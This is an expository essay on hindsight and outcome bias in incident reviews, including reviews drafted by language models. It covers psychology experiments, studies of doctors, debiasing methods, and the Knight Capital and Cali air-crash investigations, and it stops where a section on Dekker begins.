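# Hindsight bias in incident reviews written by language models, and whether accident-investigation methods correct it

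## Hindsight bias and what a post-incident review asks

A post-incident review, or postmortem, is a written analysis of an outage, accident or other failure. It gives a timeline, names causes and lists corrective actions. Engineers and investigators have long written these reviews, and large language models (LLMs) now draft some of them. Either way, the review is written with knowledge of the outcome, which nobody had during the incident. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have measured it since Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in 1975.

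In an invented review of a website outage, the reviewer writes that at 14:02 the engineer on duty "ignored a clear warning" that a disk was filling up, and that the site went down at 14:40. The log, which is the software's running record of events, shows only that a warning appeared at 14:02 and that the engineer took no action before 14:40. The reviewer's words "ignored" and "clear" depend on knowing that the site crashed. If the disk had stopped filling at 91%, the log would contain the same warning and the same inaction, but nobody would call the warning clear or accuse the engineer of ignoring it.

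How clear the warning was at 14:02 depends on how often it appears when nothing is wrong. Hochstein (2019), in *The problem with counterfactuals*, imagines a team that has learned to skip its e-mail alerts because they call for no action 90% of the time. Measured rates can be similarly high. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026), an automatic anomaly check flagged the memory-management logs of four servers in 82–87% of the ten-minute stretches that contained no fault. Even if such a flag came up before every failure, seeing it would multiply the estimated odds of a failure by at most 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

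Something similar happened at Knight Capital, a US brokerage that lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after its order router flooded the market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013), a trade-press summary, reports that the firm was charged with having "ignored error messages". The findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), are more exact. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 automated e-mails to a group of staff, naming the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC still held that they gave Knight a chance to find the fault in time, which is fair, but "ignored"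 suggests that somebody read a warning and set it aside. The order's account of the e-mails also doesn't give the number sent on an ordinary morning, so it is hard to tell how alarming 97 would have looked.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias means judging an event more foreseeable or more likely, once one knows its outcome, than it was on the information available beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a survey of the psychological research, divide it into three components:

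- Memory distortion: misremembering one's own earlier forecast ("I said it would happen").
- Inevitability: believing that events could not have gone otherwise ("It had to happen").
- Foreseeability: believing that one could personally have predicted the event ("I knew it would happen").

These do not matter equally for a review written by an LLM. A model that first reads the log after the outage never made a forecast, so it cannot misremember one. Inevitability appears in sentences such as "the failover was bound to fail". In Roese and Vohs, foreseeability concerns one's own ability to predict, but in a review it becomes a claim that someone else, the engineer, should have known. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding bias triggers in news articles, lists that kind of wording as a sign of hindsight bias. It also lists citing early warnings without mentioning the uncertainty at the time.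 Its definition exempts retrospective accounts that acknowledge the earlier uncertainty.

Outcome bias, a separate error, is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when the decision-maker had the same information either way. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of the people who have it. Participants rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Both versions gave the 8% death rate, so a changed view of the risk does not readily explain the difference. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 online participants,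 and outcomes again affected the ratings.

Suppose a software release takes a site down. A reviewer who knows this and therefore writes that the release was obviously risky may be showing hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts that the risk was one in a hundred, but calls the decision poor because the site went down, is showing outcome bias. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, found a version of outcome bias in lessons that models write for their own later use. When the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance, models that read the resulting lesson switched to the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an unrelated note instead.

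### Finding the cause and judging the decision

Knowing the outcome biases only some parts of a review. Much of the work is establishing what mechanism produced the failure, and the outcome is evidence for that, often the best available.

The causes of Knight's failure went back years. The firm stopped using a function named Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. When Knight later added code to its router for a new trading program, the new code reused a flag, a yes/no marker, that had once switched on Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On August 1 orders carrying the flag reached that server and triggered Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders into the market long after it had filled the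 customers' requests.

An investigator reaches this explanation by working back from the flood of orders. Made-up numbers can show how strong that evidence is. Suppose that before the market opened, someone with the deployment records put the chance that one server lacked the new code at 2%. Seven servers then process orders correctly and the eighth does not. Suppose this pattern is 90% likely if the eighth server lacks the code and 1% likely otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65%. Knowing the outcome can therefore justify a large change in the probability of the cause, from P(cause | log) to P(cause | outcome, log), where the bar means "given".

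Reviewers also judge whether anyone could have foreseen the failure, whether a decision was reasonable and whether a rule was missing. Those judgments depend on P(outcome | information at time t), where t is the moment of the decision. The outcome is not part of the information at time t, so learning it later is no reason to raise that probability. Roese and Vohs give the example of a physician who sees no tumor on an X-ray and a second physician who plainly sees one on a later film. The second physician should use the later film to treat the patient, but nobody should use it to judge what the first ought to have seen.

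Findings about missing rules are easy to get wrong because the same sentence can serve as a plan for next time and as a judgment of what people should have done. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the deployment. Reviewers can freely use the outcome to plan for next time, since a second check might well have caught the forgotten server. But to claim that Knight should already have had the rule in July 2012, they need evidence from that time. The SEC's order includes some. Other groups at Knight had written deployment procedures, and a federal rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to control the risks of their market access. So a should-have finding, meaning one that names an action someone did not take, can be sound, but only if it rests on something other than the outcome.

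Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016), in *Debriefing Facilitation Guide*, written for the online marketplace Etsy, complain that investigators list what people failed to do and then label one of these non-events the cause. In any incident there are countless things that nobody did, and knowing the outcome makes one of them stand out. Hochstein (2024), in *What if everybody did everything right?*, proposes asking how the incident could have happened if everyone had made the best decision they could with the information they had. This assumption is close to what accident investigators call local rationality.

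Removing names and blame from a review does not necessarily remove hindsight bias. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook for reliability engineers, shows a deliberately bad postmortem that holds one engineer solely responsible and uses the phrase "careless ignorance". A reviewer could delete the accusation and the phrase and still write, with no better grounds, that the failure was plainly foreseeable.

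The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that a rational judge who learns that an event happened should often raise their estimate of how strongly the earlier evidence supported it. One reason is that the judge rarely has all the evidence that people had on the spot. Evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, so the fact that the event happened is some sign that the unseen evidence pointed toward it. The other reason is that even a judge with all the evidence may be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines a statistician torn between two versions of a formula, one giving a 0.999 chance of cancer after exposure to a chemical and the other 0.001. If the exposed person then gets cancer, the statistician should lean toward 0.999.

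This seems right, and Baron and Hershey had already allowed that an outcome can be a fair clue to what a decision-maker knew. But Hedden's argument supports revising only the reviewer's estimate of P(outcome | information at time t), and only as far as the outcome reveals something about the earlier evidence. In the disk example, one crash would add little to a record of how often the warning had come to nothing. A full log also leaves less of the evidence unseen, though it never includes everything an engineer saw. The LessWrong essay *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, which extends Hedden's argument to people's estimates of their own earlier opinions, concedes that the argument doesn't apply when someone is certain what the earlier probability was. Hedden also grants that people may shift their estimates further than the evidence warrants.

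### The hindsight shift

Measuring how far a judgment has moved requires a baseline. A foresight judgment is an estimate made by someone who has seen only what was available before the outcome. The hindsight shift is the difference between that and the estimate of a judge who knows the outcome, in percentage points:

hindsight shift = estimate of the earlier likelihood, knowing the outcome − foresight judgment

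For the disk warning it might come out like this:

- Reviewer A, whose log stops at 14:02, puts the chance of an outage that afternoon at 15%.
- Reviewer B, who has the full log, says the chance at 14:02 was 50%, so the shift is 50 − 15 = 35 points.

Experimenters can question the same people before and after an event, or compare two groups, only one of which learns the outcome. The group comparison is easy to set up with a language model, because a fresh session of the same model doesn't have the outcome unless someone supplies it or the model learned it in training. If Hedden is right, part of a positive shift may be legitimate. Reviewer A's 15% is also not correct merely because Reviewer A did not know the outcome. To check it, someone would have to count how often such warnings had preceded outages.

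### What an LLM agent does, and where the outcome gets in

An LLM agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a log search, repeatedly during a task. To review an incident, the agent takes in logs, responders' chat messages and the tickets reporting the problem. It searches these for events around the failure, then drafts a timeline and lists of causes and actions. *LLM4Log* (2026), a survey of language models in log analysis, describes similar inputs, sometimes with alerts and deployment records, and outputs that range from a description of the root cause to advice on repair. The prompt can be short. One in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) instructs a model to act as a senior reliability engineer and produce a single document containing the probable cause, a severity ranking, a repair plan and a post-mortem.

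Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, built a system that diagnoses incidents in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. It starts with a recording of several gigabytes and a ticket that gives a rough time and sometimes a guess at the cause. The system locates the last normal moment and the first error and condenses the surrounding data into a timeline. Several agents then propose causes separately, and the system ranks them. In a test on 12 past incidents, the system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10, compared with 8 for a single agent. The test covered only causal diagnosis, not whether an engineer should have foreseen the fault, so the score does not show how the system would judge people.

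Outcome knowledge can reach such an agent through the prompt, through the record and through the model's training data.

Asking a model for the postmortem of last night's outage tells it that there was an outage. The ticket may also include a theory about the cause. In early trials, Seegers and colleagues saw a single agent fixate on causes suggested by the person who filed the ticket, so they removed the theory from the shared description and gave it to one agent working in its own session. In one incident, the single agent used for comparison followed a misleading theory, but in another, only the agent that had received the theory produced a fully correct explanation. At least for diagnosis, then, withholding what people concluded afterwards can make the explanation less accurate.

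Parts of an incident record reveal the outcome because people write them after it is known. Examples are severity labels and chat messages sent after the fix. Extracting the minutes around the first error also reveals the outcome, because only someone who knows about the failure can choose them. Deleting the words that reveal the outcome may not help much. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) had four language models diagnose hospital patients from different texts about the same admission. The models were right 25.4% of the time with a text rebuilt from arrival records and earlier medical history, 39.7% with summaries drawn from notes written after the diagnosis, and 45.3% with the history section of the discharge notes. Removing the names of diagnoses left the gap unchanged. Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on hindsight, because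 the later notes also contain things that a patient could have told the doctor on arrival. The comparison with incident reviews fits tickets and written summaries better than machine logs, which have timestamps and can be cut off at a chosen moment.

Training data is harder to control, since a model may have been trained on an account of the incident before it receives any logs. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of economic data and asked for market forecasts. In all six models of the 2026 generation, adding only the date to an otherwise undated snapshot made forecasts for crisis months more pessimistic relative to those for calm months. The study tested market forecasts, but knowledge from training could affect reviews of any well-known failure in the same way. A private outage from last week is unlikely to be in any model's training data, but Knight Capital's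 failure very likely is, so a model that receives only the firm's deployment records from July 2012 may still draw on what it learned about August 1.

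## Experiments on people who know the outcome

Psychologists first measured hindsight bias by comparing people who knew how an event had ended with people who did not. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage stops before the war ends and includes facts that favor each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their raiding tactics, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

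One group of students read only this passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence with the outcome of the war. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four got a false one. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, given the passage, with their estimates adding up to 100%. The averages below come from 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem, 20 to a group.

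| Ending | Estimate by students who heard no ending | Estimate by students who heard this ending | Hindsight shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 points |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 points |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 points |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 points |

Students who were told an ending rated it as more likely than students who were told none, whichever ending they heard. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and three more events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, hearing an ending raised the probability students gave it, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Only 2.1% of those who heard an ending gave it a probability of 100%. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students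 gave it, and the multiplier tended to be larger for endings that the uninformed group had thought unlikely. This is a problem for incident reviews, since many outages are events that the people on duty thought unlikely.

The students also rated, on a scale of one to seven, how much each statement in the passage had mattered to the result. Among Hebrew-speaking students, the statement about officers learning caution scored 5.78 with those told of a British victory, 4.11 with those told of a Gurkha victory, and 4.28 with those told no ending. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the surprise attack at Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A reviewer makes a similar judgment of relevance when choosing which lines of a log belong in the timeline.

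In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending for each event and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The average shift was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than the 10.8 in the first experiment. In a third, 94 students guessed what students at other universities, who did not know the endings, had answered. Students who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than students who did not. This task is the closest of the three to writing a should-have finding, because both require judging what someone else could have foreseen.

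Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how outcome knowledge affects their judgment. He also allowed that they might notice the influence and be unable to undo it, and his data fit both explanations. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler asked 90 participants, recruited from psychology courses in Heidelberg, to say after each estimate whether it resembled a typical foresight answer or a typical hindsight answer. Depending on the order of the tasks, participants chose "hindsight" for 36% or 49% of the estimates they made with the outcome on the page, and for 39% or 46% of those they made without it. Their labels had little to do with whether the outcome was on the page, which supports Fischhoff's conclusion.

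In one of his explanations, he compares reasoning back from a known ending to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have gotten lost. This fits log reading well, but it doesn't establish whether language models have the same difficulty. The experiments could be run on models almost unchanged, with one session for each group, but the existing results come from people, mostly students.

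### Replications, averages and exceptions

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalog of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021) reran the second experiment, which included the instruction to ignore the outcome, on 890 people. They found an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). They also repeated a later experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people judge the results of scientific studies. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the effect among 608 participants was 0.40.

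The other two attempts to replicate the effect failed. In *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12, a fifth of what Chen and colleagues had found. The other failed attempt, by Pinto (2024), also combined Fischhoff's design with a measure of depressive symptoms. The two projects are so alike that they may share participants, so it would be unwise to count them as independent failures.

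Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found a mean d of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, the average answer from people who know the outcome is higher than about 65% of the answers from people who don't. Trivia questions gave larger effects than real events and case histories, so 0.39 may be somewhat high for anything resembling an incident. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, analyzed 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, cite the 0.39 and call the effect "large and pervasive". But a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35, so the two estimates are close and the disagreement is mostly about how to describe them.

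Some researchers now doubt that hindsight bias is as general as often assumed. Rubin quotes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, which tested whether scientists who register their plans before collecting data are less likely to find their results unsurprising afterwards. The study found no support for this idea. After looking at the literature again, Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. Their view carries some weight because Blank has long studied the subject.

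Some experiments have found the opposite effect, in which people rate an outcome as less foreseeable after learning it. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021), 91 German adults listened to 16 everyday stories and imagined themselves in them. They rated how foreseeable and how inevitable each outcome was on scales from 0 to 100, before and after hearing it. Foreseeability ratings fell by 12.6 points and inevitability ratings by 8.5, and both fell further when the story ended badly. Only the memory component of hindsight bias showed the usual effect, with participants recalling their own expectations as 7.2 points closer to the outcome than they had been.

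The wording of the questions may explain part of this. Before the ending, participants rated whether they knew how the situation would turn out, without reference to any particular result. Someone who felt sure that a story would end well, as these participants tended to, could give a high rating and then a low one after learning that it had ended badly. Groß and Bayen also point out that their stories did not explain the ending. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger for outcomes with a straightforward causal explanation, and that a surprising outcome can strengthen it once people have found an explanation that fits. Incident reviewers look for such an explanation, so a reviewer who has found the root cause is probably more prone to the bias than someone who has only heard the outcome, although none of these experiments tested reviewers.

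### Doctors who review other doctors

Students reading about a war in 1814 have no expertise and nothing at stake. Studies of doctors are better evidence, because doctors routinely judge each other's decisions after something has gone wrong.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, collected 21 cases in which a patient was harmed under anesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in the severity of the harm, changing a permanent injury to a temporary one or a temporary injury to a permanent one. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from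 permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

This is outcome bias, since the reviewers rated the care rather than estimating how likely the harm had been. It is also a demanding test, because every patient in the study was injured and only the duration of the injury differed. An incident reviewer might see the same contrast between two outages with the same cause, one lasting four minutes and the other four hours.

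Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, measured outcome bias and hindsight bias in 191 Dutch doctors, most of them in emergency medicine. Each doctor read four cases, chosen to range from excellent to poor care. The doctors were told, at random, that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. They rated the care and estimated the probability of a bad outcome.

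| Case and standard of care | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: outcome withheld | Bad outcome known | Shift | Care rated adequate: outcome withheld | Bad outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, excellent | 6.6% | 8.0% | 1.4 points | similar | similar |
| Abdominal pain, good | 14.9% | 32.4% | 17.5 points | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma, below average | 32.1% | 43.5% | 11.4 points | 31% | 9% |
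| Chest pain, poor | 49.2% | 62.2% | 13.0 points | 8% | 5% |

The abdominal pain case shows how much this could harm a person under review. Most doctors who did not know the outcome thought the care adequate, but most of those who knew it was bad did not. In the chest pain case, knowing the outcome mainly made doctors more lenient. Hardly any approved of the care when the outcome was bad or unknown, but 24% did when they knew the patient had recovered. Plaum and colleagues point out that hospitals are more likely to investigate cases with poor outcomes, so poor care that ends well can escape notice. Reviewers probably judge near misses in software operations with the same leniency.

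Knowing the outcome did not change the doctors' estimates in the headache case. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad outcome in that case is so rare that all the doctors recognized this, regardless of what they had been told. The estimates in the table may also be an imperfect measure of hindsight bias, because some doctors may have given the probability of a bad outcome as they saw it at the time of the study, instead of as they would have seen it at the bedside.

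The study closest to an incident inquiry is small and qualitative. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias in the Process*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) based a written case on a published investigation of a homicide by a psychiatric patient. They gave it to groups of doctors in England and Wales and revealed an ending halfway through the discussion. Some groups heard that the patient had killed someone, some that the patient had died by suicide, and some that nothing had happened. In the preliminary results, from ten participants, the doctors kept the treatment plans they had already favored but read the case differently. Those who learned of a homicide began to stress passages about risk to others that they had given less attention before, much as Fischhoff's students found different facts important after different endings. Those who learned that nothing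 had happened thought much better of the original plan.

### The by-product account

Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2000 that hindsight bias is a by-product of the way memory keeps knowledge up to date. Their account applies to people who answer a question, learn the correct answer and later try to recall what they first said. Suppose a woman guesses that a pie has more cholesterol than a cake, based on a vague belief about how much fat each contains. She then learns that the cake has more, and her belief about the fat in cakes shifts to fit. Weeks later, she is asked for her original guess and can't remember it, so she works it out again from her revised belief and concludes that she must have said the cake. Her recollection is wrong, but the revised belief will help her compare desserts more accurately in future.

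There is some evidence that people's memories of their earlier estimates become less accurate as their knowledge improves. In a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people's memories of their own estimates shifted even when they had learned only the true values of other objects in the same domain. Their estimates for new objects also improved.

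The account is plausible for memory, but it is a weaker excuse for an outside investigator, who has no earlier guess to reconstruct. Fischhoff anticipated part of the argument by imagining a judge who knows of four wars just like the Gurkha one, two of which the Gurkhas won. A Gurkha victory in a fifth should raise the judge's estimate for such wars, from 50% to 60% if the judge simply counts cases. But in his second and third experiments, Fischhoff asked participants what people who didn't know the outcome would say, or had said, rather than about such wars in general. Learning about mountain warfare doesn't change the correct answer to that question. The participants can't all have been right, because groups told incompatible outcomes each credited the same uninformed students with extra foresight of the outcome that group had heard.

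Salmen and colleagues challenge the memory accounts more directly. If learning an outcome permanently changes how people represent a situation, they should be unable to return to an unbiased estimate. Participants read short scenarios with two possible outcomes. When the text included the outcome and they were told to answer as if they did not know it, they gave that outcome an average probability of 58.9%. Immediately afterwards, they reread the scenario without the sentence that gave the outcome, along with a reminder to try not to use that knowledge, and the average dropped to 49.2%. People who had not yet seen the outcome gave 49.8%.

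Salmen and colleagues prefer a conversational explanation. When an experimenter displays an outcome prominently, people assume it is relevant even if told it isn't, and when it disappears they assume they may leave it out. That may be correct, but some participants may have guessed which way to move their estimates, because they had learned about hindsight bias at the start and being asked the same question twice invites a different answer. An average that matches the foresight figure also does not show that each person recovered the estimate they would have made without knowing the outcome.

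Some of the improvement remained two weeks later, when 64 of the participants estimated the probabilities again without the outcome on the page. Their estimates averaged 54.2% for scenarios they had last answered without the outcome in view. The average was 63.2% for scenarios they had last answered with the outcome in view, even though they had first made a forecast for those scenarios without knowing the outcome.

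### What reduces hindsight bias

Warnings are the easiest correction to apply and have the poorest record. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome reduced the average shift by only 1.6 points. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 study of his in which the bias persisted even though participants had learned about it and been told to avoid it. Pohl and Hell (1996) reported a similar result in *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*. The participants in Heidelberg were also about nine points above the foresight figure on their first attempt, despite a full explanation of the effect.

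A legal experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how knowing the outcome affects findings of fault. The figures here come from Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* (2007). A city had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, and participants judged whether the risk of a flood justified the expense. The instructions set the threshold at a 10% chance of flooding. Among participants who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought no precaution was necessary, leaving 24% who did not. Among those who also knew that a flood had occurred, 57% found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood but was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent. The warning reduced the 33-point gap between the first two groups by one point.

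Making people argue for the other outcomes works better. Hal Arkes, David Faust and colleagues tested this in 1988 by giving practicing neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis. Others were told that one was correct and estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing. Half of the participants also had to write a reason why each diagnosis might be right. Among those who knew the answer, roughly 60% showed hindsight bias without this exercise and roughly 40% with it.

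The exercise did reduce the bias, though many of the neuropsychologists still showed it. Roese and Vohs suggest it might help because new information strengthens whatever in memory agrees with it and leaves the rest inactive, so having to explain a different outcome makes people recall the facts they had neglected. They, too, conclude that considering alternative causal explanations can reduce the bias. In the disk example, before judging whether the warning was clear, a reviewer would have to write down why the engineer could reasonably have expected the disk to stop filling.

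The meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues is less encouraging, because studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not produce smaller effects than other studies. However, it groups all such attempts together, so the combined result could hide a method that works among warnings that don't. The studies it compares also differ in many other ways. The experiment on neuropsychologists compared people reading the same case, so it is better evidence about that particular exercise, although it is only one experiment.

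Masking the outcome prevents hindsight bias, because the reviewer has no knowledge of the outcome to correct for. The uninformed groups in all these experiments are in effect masked reviewers. In the abdominal pain case of Plaum and colleagues, masked doctors approved of the care nearly twice as often as doctors who knew of the bad outcome. However, masked reviewers cannot trace the cause of a failure, because they do not know what failed. Masking can also be incomplete. Someone who receives a log for review will suspect that something went wrong, whereas doctors in an experiment with random outcomes have less reason to.

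Forensic scientists have a procedure that deals with this conflict by changing the order in which an examiner receives information. Itiel Dror and colleagues described it in 2015 as linear sequential unmasking. The problem they had in mind arises when an examiner compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a clean print from a suspect. After seeing the clean print, the examiner may find its features in the smudge. To prevent this, the work goes in steps:

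1. A colleague who manages the case holds back information that the comparison doesn't require, such as a confession.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, then records its features and a level of confidence in them.
3. The examiner receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. If the comparison changes the examiner's reading of the crime-scene print, the examiner may revise the first record only within set limits, and has to document each change.

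The examiner eventually sees everything relevant, but makes a first reading that the suspect's print could not have influenced. In the equivalent procedure for an outage, the reviewer would get a log that stops at 14:02 and write an estimate of the risk at that moment. The reviewer would then get the rest of the log and look for the cause. If the reviewer later found that someone should have known or done something at 14:02, they would have to explain any disagreement with the first estimate. Keeping that estimate matters because the participants in Heidelberg readily drifted toward their last answer.

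The analogy is imperfect because a fingerprint examiner who sees the suspect's print still doesn't know whether it matches, while a reviewer who reads the end of the log knows that the site went down. The evidence for the forensic procedure also comes mainly from experiments in which irrelevant context swayed examiners, and much less from trials of the procedure itself.

None of the experiments described here tested a correction on professional incident investigators. The practicing neuropsychologists were diagnosing a patient, and the doctors who discussed the homicide case received no correction. Masking would also be hard to arrange in most companies, because an engineer who reviews an outage usually knows how it ended before opening the log. The first reading would have to come from someone outside the team, or from a language model session given only the truncated log.

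## The 1995 Cali air crash and the reconstruction of pilots' decisions

Aircraft accident investigators know how the flight ended, and they have developed rules and methods to limit how they use that knowledge. The crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, on December 20, 1995, is a useful test of them. The facts below come from the *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official account by Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil. The report was also the target of a well-known critique.

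### The flight

Flight 965 left Miami almost two hours late with 163 people on board. Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow valley with mountains up to 14,000 feet high to the east and west, and its controllers had no radar. The Boeing 757 came in from the north after dark, in clear weather. The captain had flown to Cali 13 times, but the first officer had never flown there. They planned to fly past the airport, turn around and land on runway 01, as American Airlines crews almost always did. This route was already in the flight management computer, which stores the positions of radio beacons and can steer the aircraft to them.

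Just before 21:35 the controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report when they passed Tulua, a beacon about 33 nautical miles north of the airport. The captain took the clearance as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered that route in the computer. The computer then removed every point in between, including Tulua, from the display.

At 21:36:31 the controller offered runway 19, the same strip in the opposite direction, which allowed a straight approach from the north. The pilots agreed on it in four seconds. The first officer, who was flying, said, "Yeah, we'll have to scramble to get down. We can do it." They now had less distance in which to descend, and they had to find and study another chart and reprogram the computer.

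The new approach began at Tulua and led to Rozo, a beacon near the runway. The captain asked to fly directly to Rozo, and the controller agreed. The chart labeled Rozo as R. One of the pilots (investigators could not tell which) typed R into the computer and chose the first of the 12 beacons it listed. That beacon was Romeo, in Bogotá, about 130 miles from Cali. To get Rozo, a pilot had to type its full name. The aircraft turned left and flew roughly east for about a minute, still descending.

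At 21:38:49 the first officer asked where they were. The pilots tried to find Tulua, which was already behind them, and then turned right to get back in line with the runway, but a ridge was now in the way. The ground proximity alarm went off at 21:41:15. The first officer applied full power and raised the nose, but the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that the crew had raised to descend faster, stayed up. The voice recording ended thirteen seconds after the alarm began, when the aircraft hit the mountain at about 8,900 feet. Only four passengers survived.

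### The probable causes

Aeronautica Civil named four probable causes. All of them concern the crew, and three are should-have findings.

| Probable cause, shortened | Should-have finding? |
|---|---|
| "failure to adequately plan and execute the approach", and inadequate use of automation | Yes |
| "Failure of the flightcrew to discontinue the approach", despite numerous cues | Yes |
| "lack of situational awareness" about height, terrain and the position of beacons | No: it describes what the crew did not know, without naming an action |
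| "Failure of the flightcrew to revert to basic radio navigation" when the computer became confusing | Yes |

The investigators listed the disappearing waypoints and the mismatch between chart and computer only as contributing factors, separate from the probable causes. They had been much more understanding in their analysis, where they called choosing the first beacon on the list "a logical assumption" and wrote that the captain could not be expected to realize that Tulua was behind him. The probable causes include little of this reasoning.

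The second cause has support beyond the outcome, at least for the last two and a half minutes. By 21:39 both pilots had said aloud that they did not know where they were or where they were heading. It was dark, they were still descending, and their flight plan included a warning about critical terrain on the way down. A reviewer could conclude from these facts alone that they should have stopped descending. The case is much weaker for 21:36:38, when they accepted the runway. The investigators thought it likely that both pilots had accepted similar offers before and landed without incident, but still traced the series of errors back to that moment.

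The speedbrake finding is harder to defend. Aeronautica Civil found that the pilots had few cues that the brakes were still up, and that American had no procedure for retracting them in an escape maneuver. Yet it wrote that the crew "should have recognized" that the brakes were up. A performance study had estimated that retracting them one second into the maneuver could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point where it struck, perhaps enough to clear the trees. This estimate shows why the speedbrakes mattered, but it does not explain how the pilots, with 13 seconds left, could have been expected to notice that they were still up.

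The investigators were more careful with the controller than with the pilots. The captain had asked him two questions that made little sense and had given two position reports that did not match their times. But the controller had no radar and limited English, and the investigators concluded that he could not have known the crew was lost. They were right to judge him on the information he had, and they should have applied that standard as consistently to the pilots. Aeronautica Civil, which investigated the crash, also made the rules that Colombian controllers worked under, so it had a stake in how he was judged.

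### Errors that hindsight encourages

Sidney Dekker studies human factors, meaning how people work with machines and procedures. His 2002 paper *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* uses the Cali investigation to illustrate several errors that investigators make because they know the outcome.

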